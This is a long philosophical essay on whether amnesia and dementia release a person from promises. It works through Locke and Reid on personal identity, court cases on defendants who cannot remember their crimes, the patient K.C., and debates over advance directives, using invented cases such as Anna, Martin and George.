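In *J.N.A. Realty v Cross Bay Chelsea* (1977), the lease on a restaurant in Queens let the tenant renew for twenty-four years if it wrote to the landlord at least six months before the lease ran out. The tenant overlooked the deadline. In November 1973, more than four months after the deadline, the landlord wrote that the option had lapsed and the tenant would have to leave. The tenant tried to renew within days. New York's highest court held that a tenant who missed the deadline through its own neglect could still renew if it would otherwise lose a substantial investment in the premises and the delay had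 not harmed the landlord. It sent the case back for a finding on whether the landlord would be harmed. Chief Judge Breitel dissented because he did not think courts should rescue business people from simple carelessness.

The tenant had never promised to renew, so it broke no duty by letting the date pass. It was asking the court to restore a valuable right it had lost through an oversight. The majority could allow this, provided the landlord lost nothing except a windfall. But a customer whose taxi never comes has lost something she was entitled to, and if forgetting were a defence, she would have to bear the loss from the driver's mistake.

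### Who bears the cost

| Tradition | Does forgetting cancel the duty? | What the forgetful person owes | Once she remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish law (the Talmud) | No | A confession and an offering, where a deliberate breaker receives lashes | The oath still binds |
| Islamic law, Hanafi school | No | The same expiation as for a knowing breach | The oath has ended, because she broke it |
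| Islamic law, Shafi'i school | No, but a forgetful act does not break the oath | Nothing | The oath still binds |
| Common law of contract | No | Damages, as for any other breach | She must still perform, unless the other party has ended the contract |

The Shafi'i rule comes closest to the idea that forgetting suspends a duty, which was the best form of the cancellation view in the case of Daniel's book. Suspension works well for the dieter because nobody else was relying on the oath, most of December is still to come, and the dieter can resume keeping the oath once reminded. It works less well when a promise has a deadline and a promisee. Ruth, for example, can't later give Daniel the lift he needed at seven on Thursday.

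## Promises and amnesia: people who cannot recall giving their word

Ruth, Randy and the dieter who drank the soda all remembered eventually, and would have remembered sooner if someone had reminded them. After some brain injuries, a person may learn that she made a promise but will never recall making it. One could treat her as a promisor with an unusually good excuse. A more radical view is that she needs no excuse, because she is not the person who made the promise.

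### Locke's drunkard

The classic source for the radical view is John Locke's "Of Identity and Diversity", a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke thinks that someone can be the same man as before without being the same person. By "man" he means a human being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains, and a human being stays the same for as long as one living body does. A person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. It does this through consciousness, so a person extends back only as far as she can be conscious of past actions as her own. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, Locke thinks the result would be the same person as the prince and would be accountable only for what the prince had done, although his neighbours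 would still see the cobbler.

Locke calls "person" a "forensic term", because we use it to settle who must answer for what. He holds that if Socrates, when awake, has never been conscious of what he thought while asleep, punishing him for those thoughts would be no fairer than punishing a man for what his twin did. Likewise, he holds that someone who has lost all memory of part of his life, "beyond a possibility of retrieving" it, is the same man who lived it, but not the same person.

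Courts nevertheless punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it. Locke thinks they are right to, because they can prove what he did, he can't prove that he has no consciousness of it, and they can't reliably tell real forgetting from pretence. But he thinks it reasonable to expect that on Judgment Day, when all secrets are known, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

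Making a promise is an action like any other, so Locke's account seems to imply that a woman who has irretrievably lost the memory of making one is not the person who made it and has no duty to keep it. On this reading, the promisee has not released her, but the person who promised him no longer exists, so she has no breach to excuse. Ordinary forgetting is different, since Locke accepts that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. But then Ruth would still be the promisor only if her memory of Monday was blocked rather than decayed, and neither she nor Daniel could find out which.

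Locke's view is most attractive in a case he invented, in which two separate consciousnesses share one body, one by day and the other by night, and neither has access to what the other does. Locke takes them to be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato. It would be odd to tell the night-man that he must keep the day-man's promises. A woman with amnesia, however, has a gap in her own memories, and no second consciousness in her body still has the missing ones.

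The account also has an awkward result for promises made *to* her. Suppose she lent her savings to a cousin, who promised to pay her back, and she then lost her memory of the loan in an accident. If she is no longer the person who made the loan, the cousin owes her nothing. Hardly anyone would accept this, but Locke's account can't release her from her own promises without also releasing others from their promises to her. A defender could say that Locke was writing about reward and punishment, not loans, and most of his examples do concern wrongdoing. The cousin would then still owe the money, but the defender could no longer claim that memory decides who is party to a promise.

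### The general and the schoolboy

Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), made the best-known objection to Locke with a story about a brave officer. As a boy, he robbed an orchard and was flogged for it at school. As a young officer, he captured an enemy standard and still remembered the flogging. As a general late in life, he remembered capturing the standard but had completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's account, the general is the same person as the young officer, and the young officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. That is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

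Suppose another boy took part of the blame for robbing the orchard, and the future general promised to repay him one day. The young officer remembers the promise and owes the repayment. On this theory, the general is the same person as the officer, so he owes whatever the officer still owed. But the theory also implies that the general is not the person who made the promise, so he owes nothing. It therefore doesn't settle whether his old schoolfriend has a claim.

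Reid held that identity requires the continued existence of one being. Memory gives a person evidence that he did something, but it doesn't make him the one who did it. On this view the general must repay his friend, and a promisor with amnesia is still bound, though she has lost her best evidence that she is. Other people can provide evidence in its place. Reid believed that the continuing being was simple and indivisible. Many readers will doubt this, but his point about promises doesn't depend on it, since we could say instead that the promisor is the living human being who gave her word.

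Later philosophers, among them H. P. Grice, Anthony Quinton and Derek Parfit, tried to keep the connection with memory and avoid the contradiction by replacing direct memory with overlapping chains of memory. The general need not remember the flogging if he remembers a time when he remembered it, or can reach it through several such steps. This makes him the same person as the boy, and also the promisor.

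Amnesia can remove a link from the chain. Suppose a woman made a promise during the two years before her accident, and she has lost all memory of those years. Nothing she now remembers leads back to the day she made it. But on that day she remembered her tenth birthday, and she still remembers it today. If we may follow the links in both directions, the chain runs from today back to the birthday and then forward to the promise. Only someone who had lost every memory of her life would fall outside it. Parfit also counted other links, such as lasting beliefs, intentions and character traits, and a person who has lost all her memories may still have many of these.

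Such links come in degrees, but if a promise bound less firmly when few of them remained, that would defeat much of the purpose of asking for one. A promisee often asks for a promise because people change and he wants a commitment that will still hold if the promisor changes.

### Two men who could not remember the crime

Judges have had to decide what to do with defendants who say they remember nothing. In July 1959 someone shot a policeman dead in the entrance to a block of flats in West London. Guenter Podola, who was tried for the murder and could be hanged if convicted, said he had lost his memory of everything up to the day after his arrest. *Podola Defence Rests Case* (The Press, 1959) reported the prosecution's reply that he was pretending, for "the strongest motive in the world".

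According to Brown's case note *R. v. Podola* (1960), Podola's was the first recorded English case in which the defence relied on memory loss to try to prevent a trial. His lawyer compared him to a railway engine that had shed a carriage and was still running. After nine days on this and a related legal question, the trial court found that the amnesia was not genuine. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that even genuine amnesia would not have made him unfit for trial. A defendant was fit if he could enter a plea, knew that he could object to jurors, and could follow the case.

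The judges feared that any other rule would attract people with no credible defence, and Podola was hanged. The prosecution had warned that courts would be unable to try any drunk, or any motorist who had hit his head in a crash. Brown thought this exaggerated, because a prisoner found unfit for trial could be detained for life. He also objected that the court assumed that a defendant with amnesia was guilty. A concussed motorist might have driven recklessly because someone forced him to and then fled the scene.

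In the American case of Robert Wilson, the government accepted that the amnesia was real. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1968), in *Robert Wilson, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee*, recounts that in October 1964 two men in Washington stole a car at gunpoint, robbed a pharmacy about twenty minutes later and hit a tree during the police chase. One man in the car was dead, and the other, Wilson, had a fractured skull. When he woke three weeks later, he had permanently lost his memory of everything since the afternoon of the robberies. A judge first found him unfit for trial and sent him to hospital for fourteen months. After the hospital reported that he had no mental disorder, the case went ahead and the trial judge convicted him.

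The appeal court held that amnesia does not in itself rule out a trial, but it sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Wilson's amnesia had made his trial unfair. The judge had to consider how far Wilson had been able to help his lawyer and give evidence, how much of the missing period the defence could reconstruct from other sources, whether the government had helped with this, and how strong the prosecution's case was. If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson would have had an alibi or another defence without his amnesia, the judge had to presume that he would have had it.

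Judge Leventhal, who voted with Wright but would have let the conviction stand, compared Wilson to a man too drunk to remember what he did. He thought both could rightly answer for what they had done, and that one could ask such a man "to hold himself to account if he is a man of conscience". Judge Fahy dissented. He thought trying Wilson was much like trying him in his absence, since Wilson could tell his lawyer nothing about the day in question. But he added that the injuries would not have relieved Wilson of responsibility if a fair trial had been possible.

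Wilson's case is awkward for Locke, who thought that courts punish the forgetful drunkard only because they can't verify his loss of memory. Nobody disputed Wilson's loss, and even the dissenting judge treated him as the person who would have to answer for the robberies. Later American courts have kept the basic rule. In *United States v. Swanson* (1978), a federal appeal court refused, "as have all other courts to consider the problem", to treat amnesia alone as making a defendant unfit for trial. Courts have been less willing to require a second inquiry after the trial. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* reports that another federal appeal court declined to do so, partly because no other circuit had.

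These judges were deciding whether a man must answer for something already done. Memory matters there because the defendant may be the only person who knows of an innocent explanation, and because punishment presupposes fault. A promise concerns something the promisor has yet to do. She need not be at fault to owe it, and she can usually do it whether or not she recalls agreeing. Someone could therefore share Locke's unease about punishing Wilson and still think that he should pay for a friend's car if he had agreed that afternoon to buy it. But the friend would have to show that there had been an agreement, and Wilson would be as badly placed to dispute this as he was to dispute the robberies.

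### A signed promise from before the accident

In March, Anna signs a letter promising her friend Peter her spare room, rent-free, for a year from September, when he starts training as a nurse. In June a car accident permanently erases her memory of the previous two years. Her family tell her about her new job and her divorce, but she had told nobody about the room. In July she advertises it. In August Peter comes back from a long trip and shows her the letter.

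Whether she had a duty to Peter in July depends on how the dispute over Daniel's book is settled. If duties depend on the facts, she already had a duty to keep the room free for him, and advertising it was a step towards breaking her promise. If they depend on what she could know or on her evidence, she may have had no such duty, because she could not easily have found out about the letter. Either way, nobody could blame her. In March she had put the promise in writing, which is a better precaution than most people take. Once she knew that she had lost two years of memory, she had some reason to ask her close friends whether she had promised them anything, but no reason to search every drawer in the house.

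After Peter shows Anna the letter, the views that disagreed about July agree that she owes him the room from September. She now has evidence of the promise and can know that it binds her, she is able to give him the room, and he has not released her. Only Locke's account gives a different answer. On his account, a person must be able to repeat the idea of a past action "with the same consciousness it had of it at first", and a letter cannot give her that. She would know that her own hand had signed the promise and would still be free to ignore it. She may well feel that a stranger wrote the letter, and she may have no idea why she made such a generous offer. But Peter still needs somewhere to live, and he planned his year around her promise.

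If someone has answered the advertisement and signed a lease, Anna can't keep both commitments. If the lodger stays, Peter has no reason to be angry with her, but he has lost a room he was counting on, so she should explain, help him look for another and perhaps pay part of the rent. Her duty to cover the whole loss is less obvious than Ruth's, because Ruth could have written herself a note, whereas Anna could have done very little to prevent this. Still, Peter could have done even less, and her promise led him not to look elsewhere.

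Anna's signature is good evidence that she made the promise, but weaker evidence that it is still in force. Perhaps Peter released her over the telephone in April, or they agreed that the promise would not hold if her mother fell ill and she needed the room. Before the accident, Anna could have reminded him of this. Now Peter is the only one who remembers what they agreed, and he is also the one making the claim. The court in Wilson's case asked whether the government had helped the defendant to reconstruct what he had forgotten, and Anna can ask Peter for the same help. He should show her the messages they exchanged before and after the letter, and tell her about anything that counts against his claim.

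How much more evidence she may ask for depends on how much she would have to give up to keep the promise. If Peter said that she had promised him a lift to the station, his word would be enough. For a year's free lodging, she may reasonably compare the handwriting and talk to a mutual friend. If the letter promised him her house, she should see a solicitor. She can't demand that he make her remember, because he couldn't do that however honest he was.

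The presumption in favour of Wilson does not apply so easily to Anna and Peter. Criminal courts lean towards the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. For Anna, neither mistake is clearly worse. If she wrongly refuses Peter, he has nowhere to live, and if she wrongly accepts, she gives away a year's rent. So she should go by what is more likely. She should probably believe a friend with a long record of honesty, even if his word is the only evidence. She may turn away a near stranger who tells the same story, since anyone who hears about her accident could make up a promise. If the stranger was telling the truth, she breaks a real promise but has a very good excuse.

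But she can't protect herself by refusing to read the letter Peter holds out. If she refuses, she is acting like the heir who burned the will, except that the person with the claim is standing in front of her.

Peter might wonder whether she is pretending, as the prosecution wondered about Podola, but she would gain little by it. A defendant could avoid a trial by convincing the court that amnesia made him unfit for one. A promisor who pretends to have forgotten still has to keep her promise once the promisee produces the letter, so at most she gets an excuse for the delay.

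### What K.C. could still do

Anna's memory was intact when she made her promise. It is less clear whether someone with anterograde amnesia can make a promise at all. A promise is a commitment about the future, and some researchers have described people with severe amnesia as stuck in the present.

Much of the evidence comes from K.C., who had extensive brain damage from a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could not recall a single event from his life or imagine one in his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he didn't know, and he described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess". But Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, argue that this conversation misled people about him. He had lost his episodic memory, which is memory of events as one experienced them, but he still had much of his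 semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts, including facts about himself.

K.C. knew when he was born, that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. Researchers asked him to place fifteen events from his life on a timeline, and he put ten in the right order. Four of the five he misplaced were events he did not know about. Before his accident he had been a daredevil who worked for rock bands, and afterwards he was calm and quiet. When researchers asked him to describe his character, he described himself as he was after the accident, so he had somehow learned about himself since the injury.

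K.C. also understood the future. He told researchers that it consisted of events that had not happened yet, and that one could change it "by doing different things" but could not change the past. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl has argued that nobody can grasp what it means for things to happen at different times without continuing to have episodic memories. Hoerl could reply that K.C. had kept only the vocabulary. Craver and colleagues take this possibility seriously, pointing out that people blind from birth use visual metaphors competently.

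Researchers therefore looked at what K.C. chose as well as what he said. They offered him choices between smaller sums of money soon and larger ones, $100 or $2,000, after delays of up to ten years. Someone who lived only in the present should take the smaller sum almost every time. K.C. was willing to wait when the later sum was large enough, and his choices were well within the range of people without his injury. Three other people with episodic amnesia also chose much as the comparison groups did.

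There is less evidence about his moral understanding. K.C. said that people who regret something might "try to make it right", which is close to what someone owes after breaking a promise. He also knew that a murderer can never undo what he did. Yet he could not name anything that he, his mother or Richard Nixon might regret. His answers show that he knew what regret is, but not how he would have weighed a promise to a friend against his own wish to stay home. His choices about money don't show this either, because nobody else stood to lose by them.

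*Memory as Social Glue* adds that K.C.'s intelligence, language and working memory were intact, and that he was polite and friendly but rarely started a conversation. So he could probably give a promise, since he could understand what he was agreeing to, that next week would come and that someone would be waiting. Keeping the promise would have been much harder, because he learned few new facts after the accident and seldom took the initiative.

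K.C.'s case also counts against memory accounts of personal identity. He could not relive any past action, so on a strict reading of Locke he became a new person whenever something left his working memory. Overlapping chains of memory don't solve the problem, because he had no episodic memories to link. But he knew where he had gone to school and what sort of man he had become. If psychological links make someone the same person over time, they have to include this kind of knowledge, and Anna gains some of it when she reads her own letter.

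### A visit next Sunday

An infection three years ago left Martin unable to form lasting memories. He remembers his earlier life well, but he forgets anything new within about fifteen minutes. One Sunday he visits his sister Claire in hospital, and as he leaves he says, "I'll come again next Sunday."

If Martin is unaware of his condition when he makes the promise, it is sincere. He intends to come and expects to, and his mistake is about his memory. But he may know that he will have forgotten by the time he reaches the bus stop, and do nothing about it. Many philosophers hold that nobody can intend to do something she is certain she won't do. On that view, Martin can wish to come but can't intend to. By saying "I'll come", he invites Claire to expect a visit that he doesn't expect himself. This misleads her if she doesn't know about his memory. If she does know, he deceives nobody, and both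 may take his words as a sign of affection.

As Liberman argued, an insincere promise can still bind, so if Claire believes Martin, he owes her the visit. By next Sunday he will have a good excuse for not thinking of it. He has little excuse today, because he knows he will forget and still has a few minutes to do something about it. Claire could blame him, like the doubtful tennis player, for making the promise as well as for breaking it.

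People with healthy memories can be in the same position for an evening. Suppose a wedding guest has drunk too much and knows from experience that she won't remember the night. She promises to send her aunt some photographs. She has little right to make that promise unless she sends herself a message about it straight away, because for her, as for Martin, a written reminder is part of what makes the promise honest.

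Martin carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he agrees to do. Out of long habit, he reads it every morning and before he goes anywhere. At Claire's bedside, he takes it out and writes, "Sunday, 2 p.m., visit Claire in hospital." Now he has good reason to believe he will come, and he can intend to. His promise is as sincere as one from someone who relies on a calendar.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address, while a woman called Inga simply recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook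 with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting what he finds there without checking it. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary.

Martin's notebook meets these conditions. If Clark and Chalmers are right, he still believes on Wednesday that he is to visit Claire, and he has not forgotten the visit. Critics reply that such a man believes only that his notebook contains the answer, and learns the rest when he reads it. Martin's sincerity doesn't depend on who is right, because he needs a reliable way of getting to the hospital on Sunday and has one whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

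The dispute matters more if something happens to the notebook. Suppose Martin's nephew tears out the page as a joke. On the critics' view, the nephew has destroyed a reminder, while on Clark and Chalmers's view, he has harmed Martin in a way similar to how the accident harmed Anna. Martin is blameless on both views, and Claire can still show him that he promised if she has kept her own note. If Martin leaves the notebook on a bus, his excuse is weaker, because he knows how much depends on it and could also have asked Claire to ring him on Sunday morning.

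The wording of the entry matters too. Martin needs to write "I promised Claire", because "Visit Claire" records where to go but not that he gave his word. If an old friend rings on Sunday and suggests lunch, he may look at the page, take the visit for a plan of his own and put it off for a week, unaware that he is no longer free to do so.

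## Promises and dementia: when understanding goes as well as memory

Anna could read her letter and understand what she had promised, as Martin could with his notebook. Dementia can erode that understanding as well as the memory of the promise, so that a person may no longer grasp that someone is waiting for him or be able to work out which train to catch. Memory and understanding may fail years apart, and the two losses affect the promise differently.

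When Frank's wife died, his brother George promised to visit him on the first Saturday of every month. Frank is nearly blind and lives an hour away by train. George reads him his post, cooks lunch and stays for the afternoon. Soon after making the promise, George learns that he has Alzheimer's disease, and it gets steadily worse over the next five years.

### While George still understands

In the first year George forgets two visits. Frank rings on both Saturdays, and George apologises and comes on the Sunday. The promise still binds him, and he is somewhat to blame, as Randy was for driving past the shop. Unlike Anna, he has warning that he will forget more, so he asks Frank to ring him on the Friday before each visit and tells his daughter Helen about the promise.

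By the second year he has forgotten making the promise. When Helen says "It's Frank's Saturday", he still knows who Frank is and that Frank can't read his own post. He believes her and fetches his coat. He is in Anna's position, except that someone has to show him the letter every month. He still has a duty to keep the promise. If Helen and Frank are both ill one weekend and nobody reminds him, he breaks it, but he is fully excused because he made sensible arrangements while he could.

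The law of England and Wales separates memory from understanding in much the same way. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity to make a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate his decision. But he may still have capacity even if he can retain the information only briefly. George can therefore decide to visit Frank if he holds the facts in mind long enough to weigh them, even if an hour later he has to read a note to find out why he is on a train.

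### Madison v. Alabama

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, during a domestic dispute in 1985. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Madison v. Alabama*, the jury at his third trial chose life imprisonment, but the judge overrode it and sentenced him to death. About thirty years later he had several strokes, and doctors diagnosed him with vascular dementia. His lawyers argued that he could not remember the killing and no longer understood why the state wanted to execute him.

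The defence's psychologist, John Goff, found that Madison knew what an execution was but did not understand Alabama's reasons for executing him. The trial court's appointed psychologist, Karl Kirkland, reported that Madison could discuss his case accurately and seemed to understand his situation. Alabama argued that only a prisoner with psychotic delusions could be too ill to be executed. A state court found Madison competent to be executed in 2016 and again in 2018.

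By then the constitutional test was whether a prisoner has a "rational understanding" of the state's reasons for executing him. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority that a state may execute a prisoner who can't remember his crime if he has this understanding, but not if delusion or dementia has left him without it. Kagan pointed out that people can understand the American Civil War very well though nobody now remembers it. If your mother tells you that your school sent you home on the first day for hitting a classmate, you can follow the story without recalling it. Someone who learns of a crime he has forgotten can also see why the state wants to punish him.

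Kagan added that memory loss can still matter indirectly. A prisoner may be unable to take in what people tell him about his crime, or may forget it almost at once, so he never gains the understanding he lacks. The Court did not decide whether this was true of Madison and sent the case back to Alabama. Three justices dissented, objecting that his lawyers had changed their argument after the Court agreed to hear the case. They too thought he was unlikely to win on memory loss alone.

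The distinction between remembering and understanding applies at least as well to promises. In his second year, George understands that he promised to visit and why it matters to Frank, much as people understand stories about their own early childhood. Memory loss still has an indirect effect, since telling George about his promise does little good if he forgets what he was told before he reaches the front door. A dementia diagnosis alone doesn't establish whether someone can understand a promise they have forgotten and why it matters, because some people with dementia can and others can't.

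But the Court required understanding partly because an execution has no retributive value if the prisoner can't grasp its meaning. Keeping a promise doesn't have to convey anything to the promisor. If George has also promised Frank fifty pounds a month towards his heating, the money will help heat Frank's home whether or not George knows why it is leaving his account. To keep his promise to visit, George has to do more than Madison, who only had to understand why the state wanted to execute him. And no one suggested that Madison would stop being guilty of murder if he lost that understanding. The judgment therefore can't show that a promisor in the same condition stops being bound.

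### From the third year to the fifth

In the third year George twice gets lost changing trains. He still wants to see Frank and can still go if Helen drives him, so he has a duty to go when someone offers to take him. If he turned down a lift because he preferred to watch television, Frank could fairly be annoyed.

The duty hasn't passed to Helen, because she never promised Frank anything and her father's illness doesn't give Frank a claim on her Saturdays. She may owe it to George to help him keep his word. If she tells Frank "I'll bring him", she has made a promise of her own. She could also go in George's place, and Frank might be very grateful if she read the post and cooked lunch as well as George did, but he still wouldn't have had a visit from his brother.

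In the fourth year George has good days and bad days. On a bad day Helen tells him that he promised to visit Frank, and he says "Yes, of course". He would say the same if she told him he had promised to visit the King. A federal appeals court considered this kind of agreement when it ruled for Madison, in a decision the Supreme Court later reversed. Judge Beverly Martin wrote, as the New York Times reported, that a prisoner does not rationally understand his punishment if he is "simply blindly accepting" what people tell him about it.

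George's duty to visit Frank seems to be suspended on bad days and to end when there are no more good ones. One could say instead that he still owes the visit on a bad day but has an excellent excuse, since Frank hasn't released him and forgetting seemed to excuse Ruth without ending her duty. But a telephone call would have been enough to send Ruth to Daniel's house with his book, and no reminder will enable George to make the visit. The book would have been just as useful to Daniel whoever delivered it, whereas George has to make the visit himself. Helen could drive him to Frank's house, but even sitting in Frank's kitchen he would be unable to do what he promised.

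People's likely expectations about who should bear the cost support this. If Frank now has to pay someone to read his post, few people would expect George to reimburse him, whereas most would expect Ruth to pay for Daniel's replacement copy. George's position would be different if he had promised that Frank would never be without help, because George's savings could pay for that.

In the fifth year, George lives in a care home. He doesn't recognise Frank, and car journeys frighten him. He no longer has any duty to visit, and he needn't apologise for the Saturdays he has missed since that duty ended. Helen should still tell Frank why his brother no longer comes.

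### His chairs, his van and his debts

George used to restore furniture. Shortly before he became ill, he agreed to restore six chairs, each priced separately, for a customer who had chosen him for his skill. He also agreed to sell his van, and he owed a timber merchant four hundred pounds. He had finished four of the chairs when he became unable to do the work.

George's duty to restore the other two chairs ends. In *Taylor v. Caldwell*, the case about the music hall that burned down, the court suggested that a painter who goes blind before finishing a commission may be excused by an unspoken condition that he keeps his sight. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts §262* (1981) covers both death and incapacity where a contract needs a particular person to perform it. George's customer therefore gets no damages, though he would have got them if George had merely forgotten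 the chairs, because liability in contract is strict. The customer must also pay for the four chairs that George finished. Wharton gives this rule for personal work paid for in instalments in *Impossibility Part 20 Continued*, a chapter of a nineteenth-century treatise.

The van and the debt are different, because anyone can hand over keys or pay a bill. Most contracts survive even the death of the person who made them, and his executors must carry them out. According to *Discharge By Impossibility Of Performance Part 4*, from another old treatise, contracts for services can survive too, if a representative could perform the services just as well.

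While George is alive, someone has to act for him. If he signed a lasting power of attorney over his property in the first year, when he still had capacity, Helen can sell the van and pay the merchant. Otherwise a court can make the decisions or appoint a deputy to make them. Under section 18 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the court's powers cover carrying out his contracts, paying his debts and discharging his other obligations, "whether legally enforceable or not".

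That last phrase seems wide enough to cover the fifty pounds a month for Frank's heating, which George promised without asking for anything in return. Helen may need the court's permission to continue the payments, because an attorney can generally make gifts only on occasions such as birthdays and weddings, or to charities that the person might have supported, and the gifts must be reasonable for the person's means.

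The court, like anyone else who decides for George under the Act, must act in his best interests, taking into account his past and present wishes, his values and whatever else he would probably have considered. A man who took promises seriously would have considered this one, so the payments may well continue. But unlike the timber merchant, Frank can't insist on being paid.

Agreements George makes after losing capacity bind him less. According to the government's notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, such a contract is generally voidable if the other party knew, or must have known, of his condition, though he must pay a reasonable price for necessities. Promises are similar. If George promises in the fourth year of his illness to give a carer his house, she is not entitled to rely on it.

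### "Take me even if I say no"

In the first year George also gave Helen an instruction: "Take me to Frank's even if I say I don't want to go." By the fourth year he belongs to a Saturday singing group that he loves, and he cries when Helen arrives with his coat to take him to Frank's.

Philosophers have debated similar conflicts mainly about medical treatment. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Ronald Dworkin argued that we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values. On this view, someone with serious dementia has lost that general ability, so his earlier decisions about how others should treat him stand, even against his present wishes, unless he changed his mind while still competent.

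Dworkin's example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man begs while competent, doctors should give him the blood, because he has made a new decision. If he begs only because an accident has deranged him, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. Dworkin admitted that many of his conclusions depend on the person surviving dementia, which memory accounts of the person would often deny.

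Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, raises that doubt about identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains her other objection, that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no use in serving interests he no longer has. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dworkin answers that some interests don't depend on experience. It makes sense to preserve a wooden boat for the sake of the sailor who loved it, even after he has died. Helen might similarly take George to see Frank because being a faithful brother mattered to him.

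Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can't form new interests of this deeper kind. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. In his third year, George may still think that a man should look after his brother, even though he can't work out the trains. On her view, Helen should then help him do what he values. But if by the fourth year he values the singing and no longer cares about the visits, his present values should decide.

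In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) uses the case of Ms Henderson to show an odd consequence of Jaworska's approach. Ms Henderson has long given a share of her income to her church and meant to do so for life, but dementia has destroyed her understanding of that commitment. On Jaworska's view, whether the commitment still matters depends on whether she cares about anything else, such as her garden. Franklin-Hall asks instead whether she can still understand why she used to give. If she can't, she has not changed her mind, and the old commitment should count alongside what she cares about now.

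Franklin-Hall reaches the opposite result for someone who has lost all memory of her past but can still reason normally. Such a person can examine her former values afresh, and if she now rejects them, they have no hold on her interests. Promises are different, because people can't withdraw them the way they can revise their own values or withdraw their own instructions. Even if Anna decided that the generosity of her old letter was foolish, she would still owe Peter the room.

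The dispute is therefore about what Helen should do for George's sake, and doesn't settle what George owes Frank. Franklin-Hall thinks ordinary moral standards stop applying to someone to the extent that he is no longer accountable for his conduct. He allows that some personal ideals may still matter to how well the person's life goes, and George's wish to be a faithful brother could be one of them. Even so, the tears seem a strong reason to let him sing. Frank can also make the decision easier by telling Helen that George needn't come. The Jehovah's Witness case differs here, because no one else could withdraw the Witness's document.

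Sometimes the promisee wants the opposite. Practical Ethics' *The last sweet years or bad romance?* describes Ulf, a married man with dementia who has grown close to Lena, another resident of his nursing home. They hold hands and kiss. Ulf's wife and children want the staff to keep the two apart, arguing that he would not have wanted this without dementia and may at times mistake Lena for his wife.

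Ulf can say clearly whose company he likes, but this doesn't show that he understands he is married. If he doesn't understand that, he is not breaking his vow, even though his wife has not released him from it. Franklin-Hall mentions that a person might think it important to stay faithful even if he one day forgot his marriage. If Ulf felt that way, the staff have a reason to consider it for his sake, along with the happiness he gets from Lena. His wife can fairly ask them to do so, but she can't require them to enforce the vow, because it was Ulf who made it, not the staff.

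### When the promisee forgets

Now suppose George stays well and Frank develops dementia instead. After two years, Frank no longer remembers that George promised to visit. If George stops coming, Frank won't complain, and nobody else will know that George has broken his word.

George still owes Frank the visits. Frank accepted the promise, and forgetting it doesn't release George. George can't get a release by asking "You don't mind if I skip this month, do you?" either, because Frank may say no out of politeness, unaware that he has any right to the visit. George has to tell Frank what he promised before asking to be let off. If Frank understands this and says "Don't be silly, you've got your own life", George is free, even if Frank later forgets the conversation.

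When Frank can no longer understand such a question, he can't release anyone. The promise may still end if it loses its point, for instance because visitors have begun to frighten him. *Impossibility Part 20*, also from Wharton's treatise, gives a similar rule for contracts: someone who becomes wholly unable to receive lessons doesn't have to pay for those the teacher never gave. But if Frank enjoys lunch with a kind man he takes for a stranger, the visits still do him good. He may also have wanted them to continue even then, like the people Franklin-Hall describes who want their grandchildren to keep visiting even if they no longer recognise them.

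It is less clear whether anyone else could release George. Some philosophers treat a promise as a transaction that needs the promisee's consent. In *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, Albrecht (2018) asks how, on this view, people could owe anything directly to someone who can't acknowledge the promise, as mourners at a grave believe they do. She extends the view to promises made by proxy and to oneself, and concludes that we can make promises to absent people if we bear responsibility for their moral and personal development.

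George doesn't need this argument for his original promise, because Frank was well enough to accept it. He would need it for a new promise, such as one made at Frank's bedside never to let anyone move him. Albrecht's condition fits a parent and a baby most easily. A brother who has made Frank's decisions for years might meet it too, although it is hard to say what responsibility for someone's development involves when his abilities are declining. A neighbour who visits on Sundays probably would not meet it.

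If a proxy can accept a promise for Frank, a proxy can presumably also release someone from one. Albrecht's condition makes this awkward, because the person responsible for Frank may be the one who made the promise. If George could speak for both of them, he could release himself whenever the journey became a nuisance, as people do with promises to themselves. The decision should therefore belong to someone else who knows Frank well and considers what is good for him. The law takes a similar approach to property. A court can consent on a person's behalf, so it could probably release someone from a debt to Frank, but only if this was in Frank's best interests.

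Promises about care are harder still. Alan once made his wife, Joan, promise never to put him in a care home. Six years later he has forgotten asking, he turns on the gas at night, and Joan is exhausted. Dresser's *Advance Care Planning* gives several reasons to limit directives about dementia, one of which is that people are poor at predicting what living with it will be like. Alan may have misjudged this when he asked for the promise.

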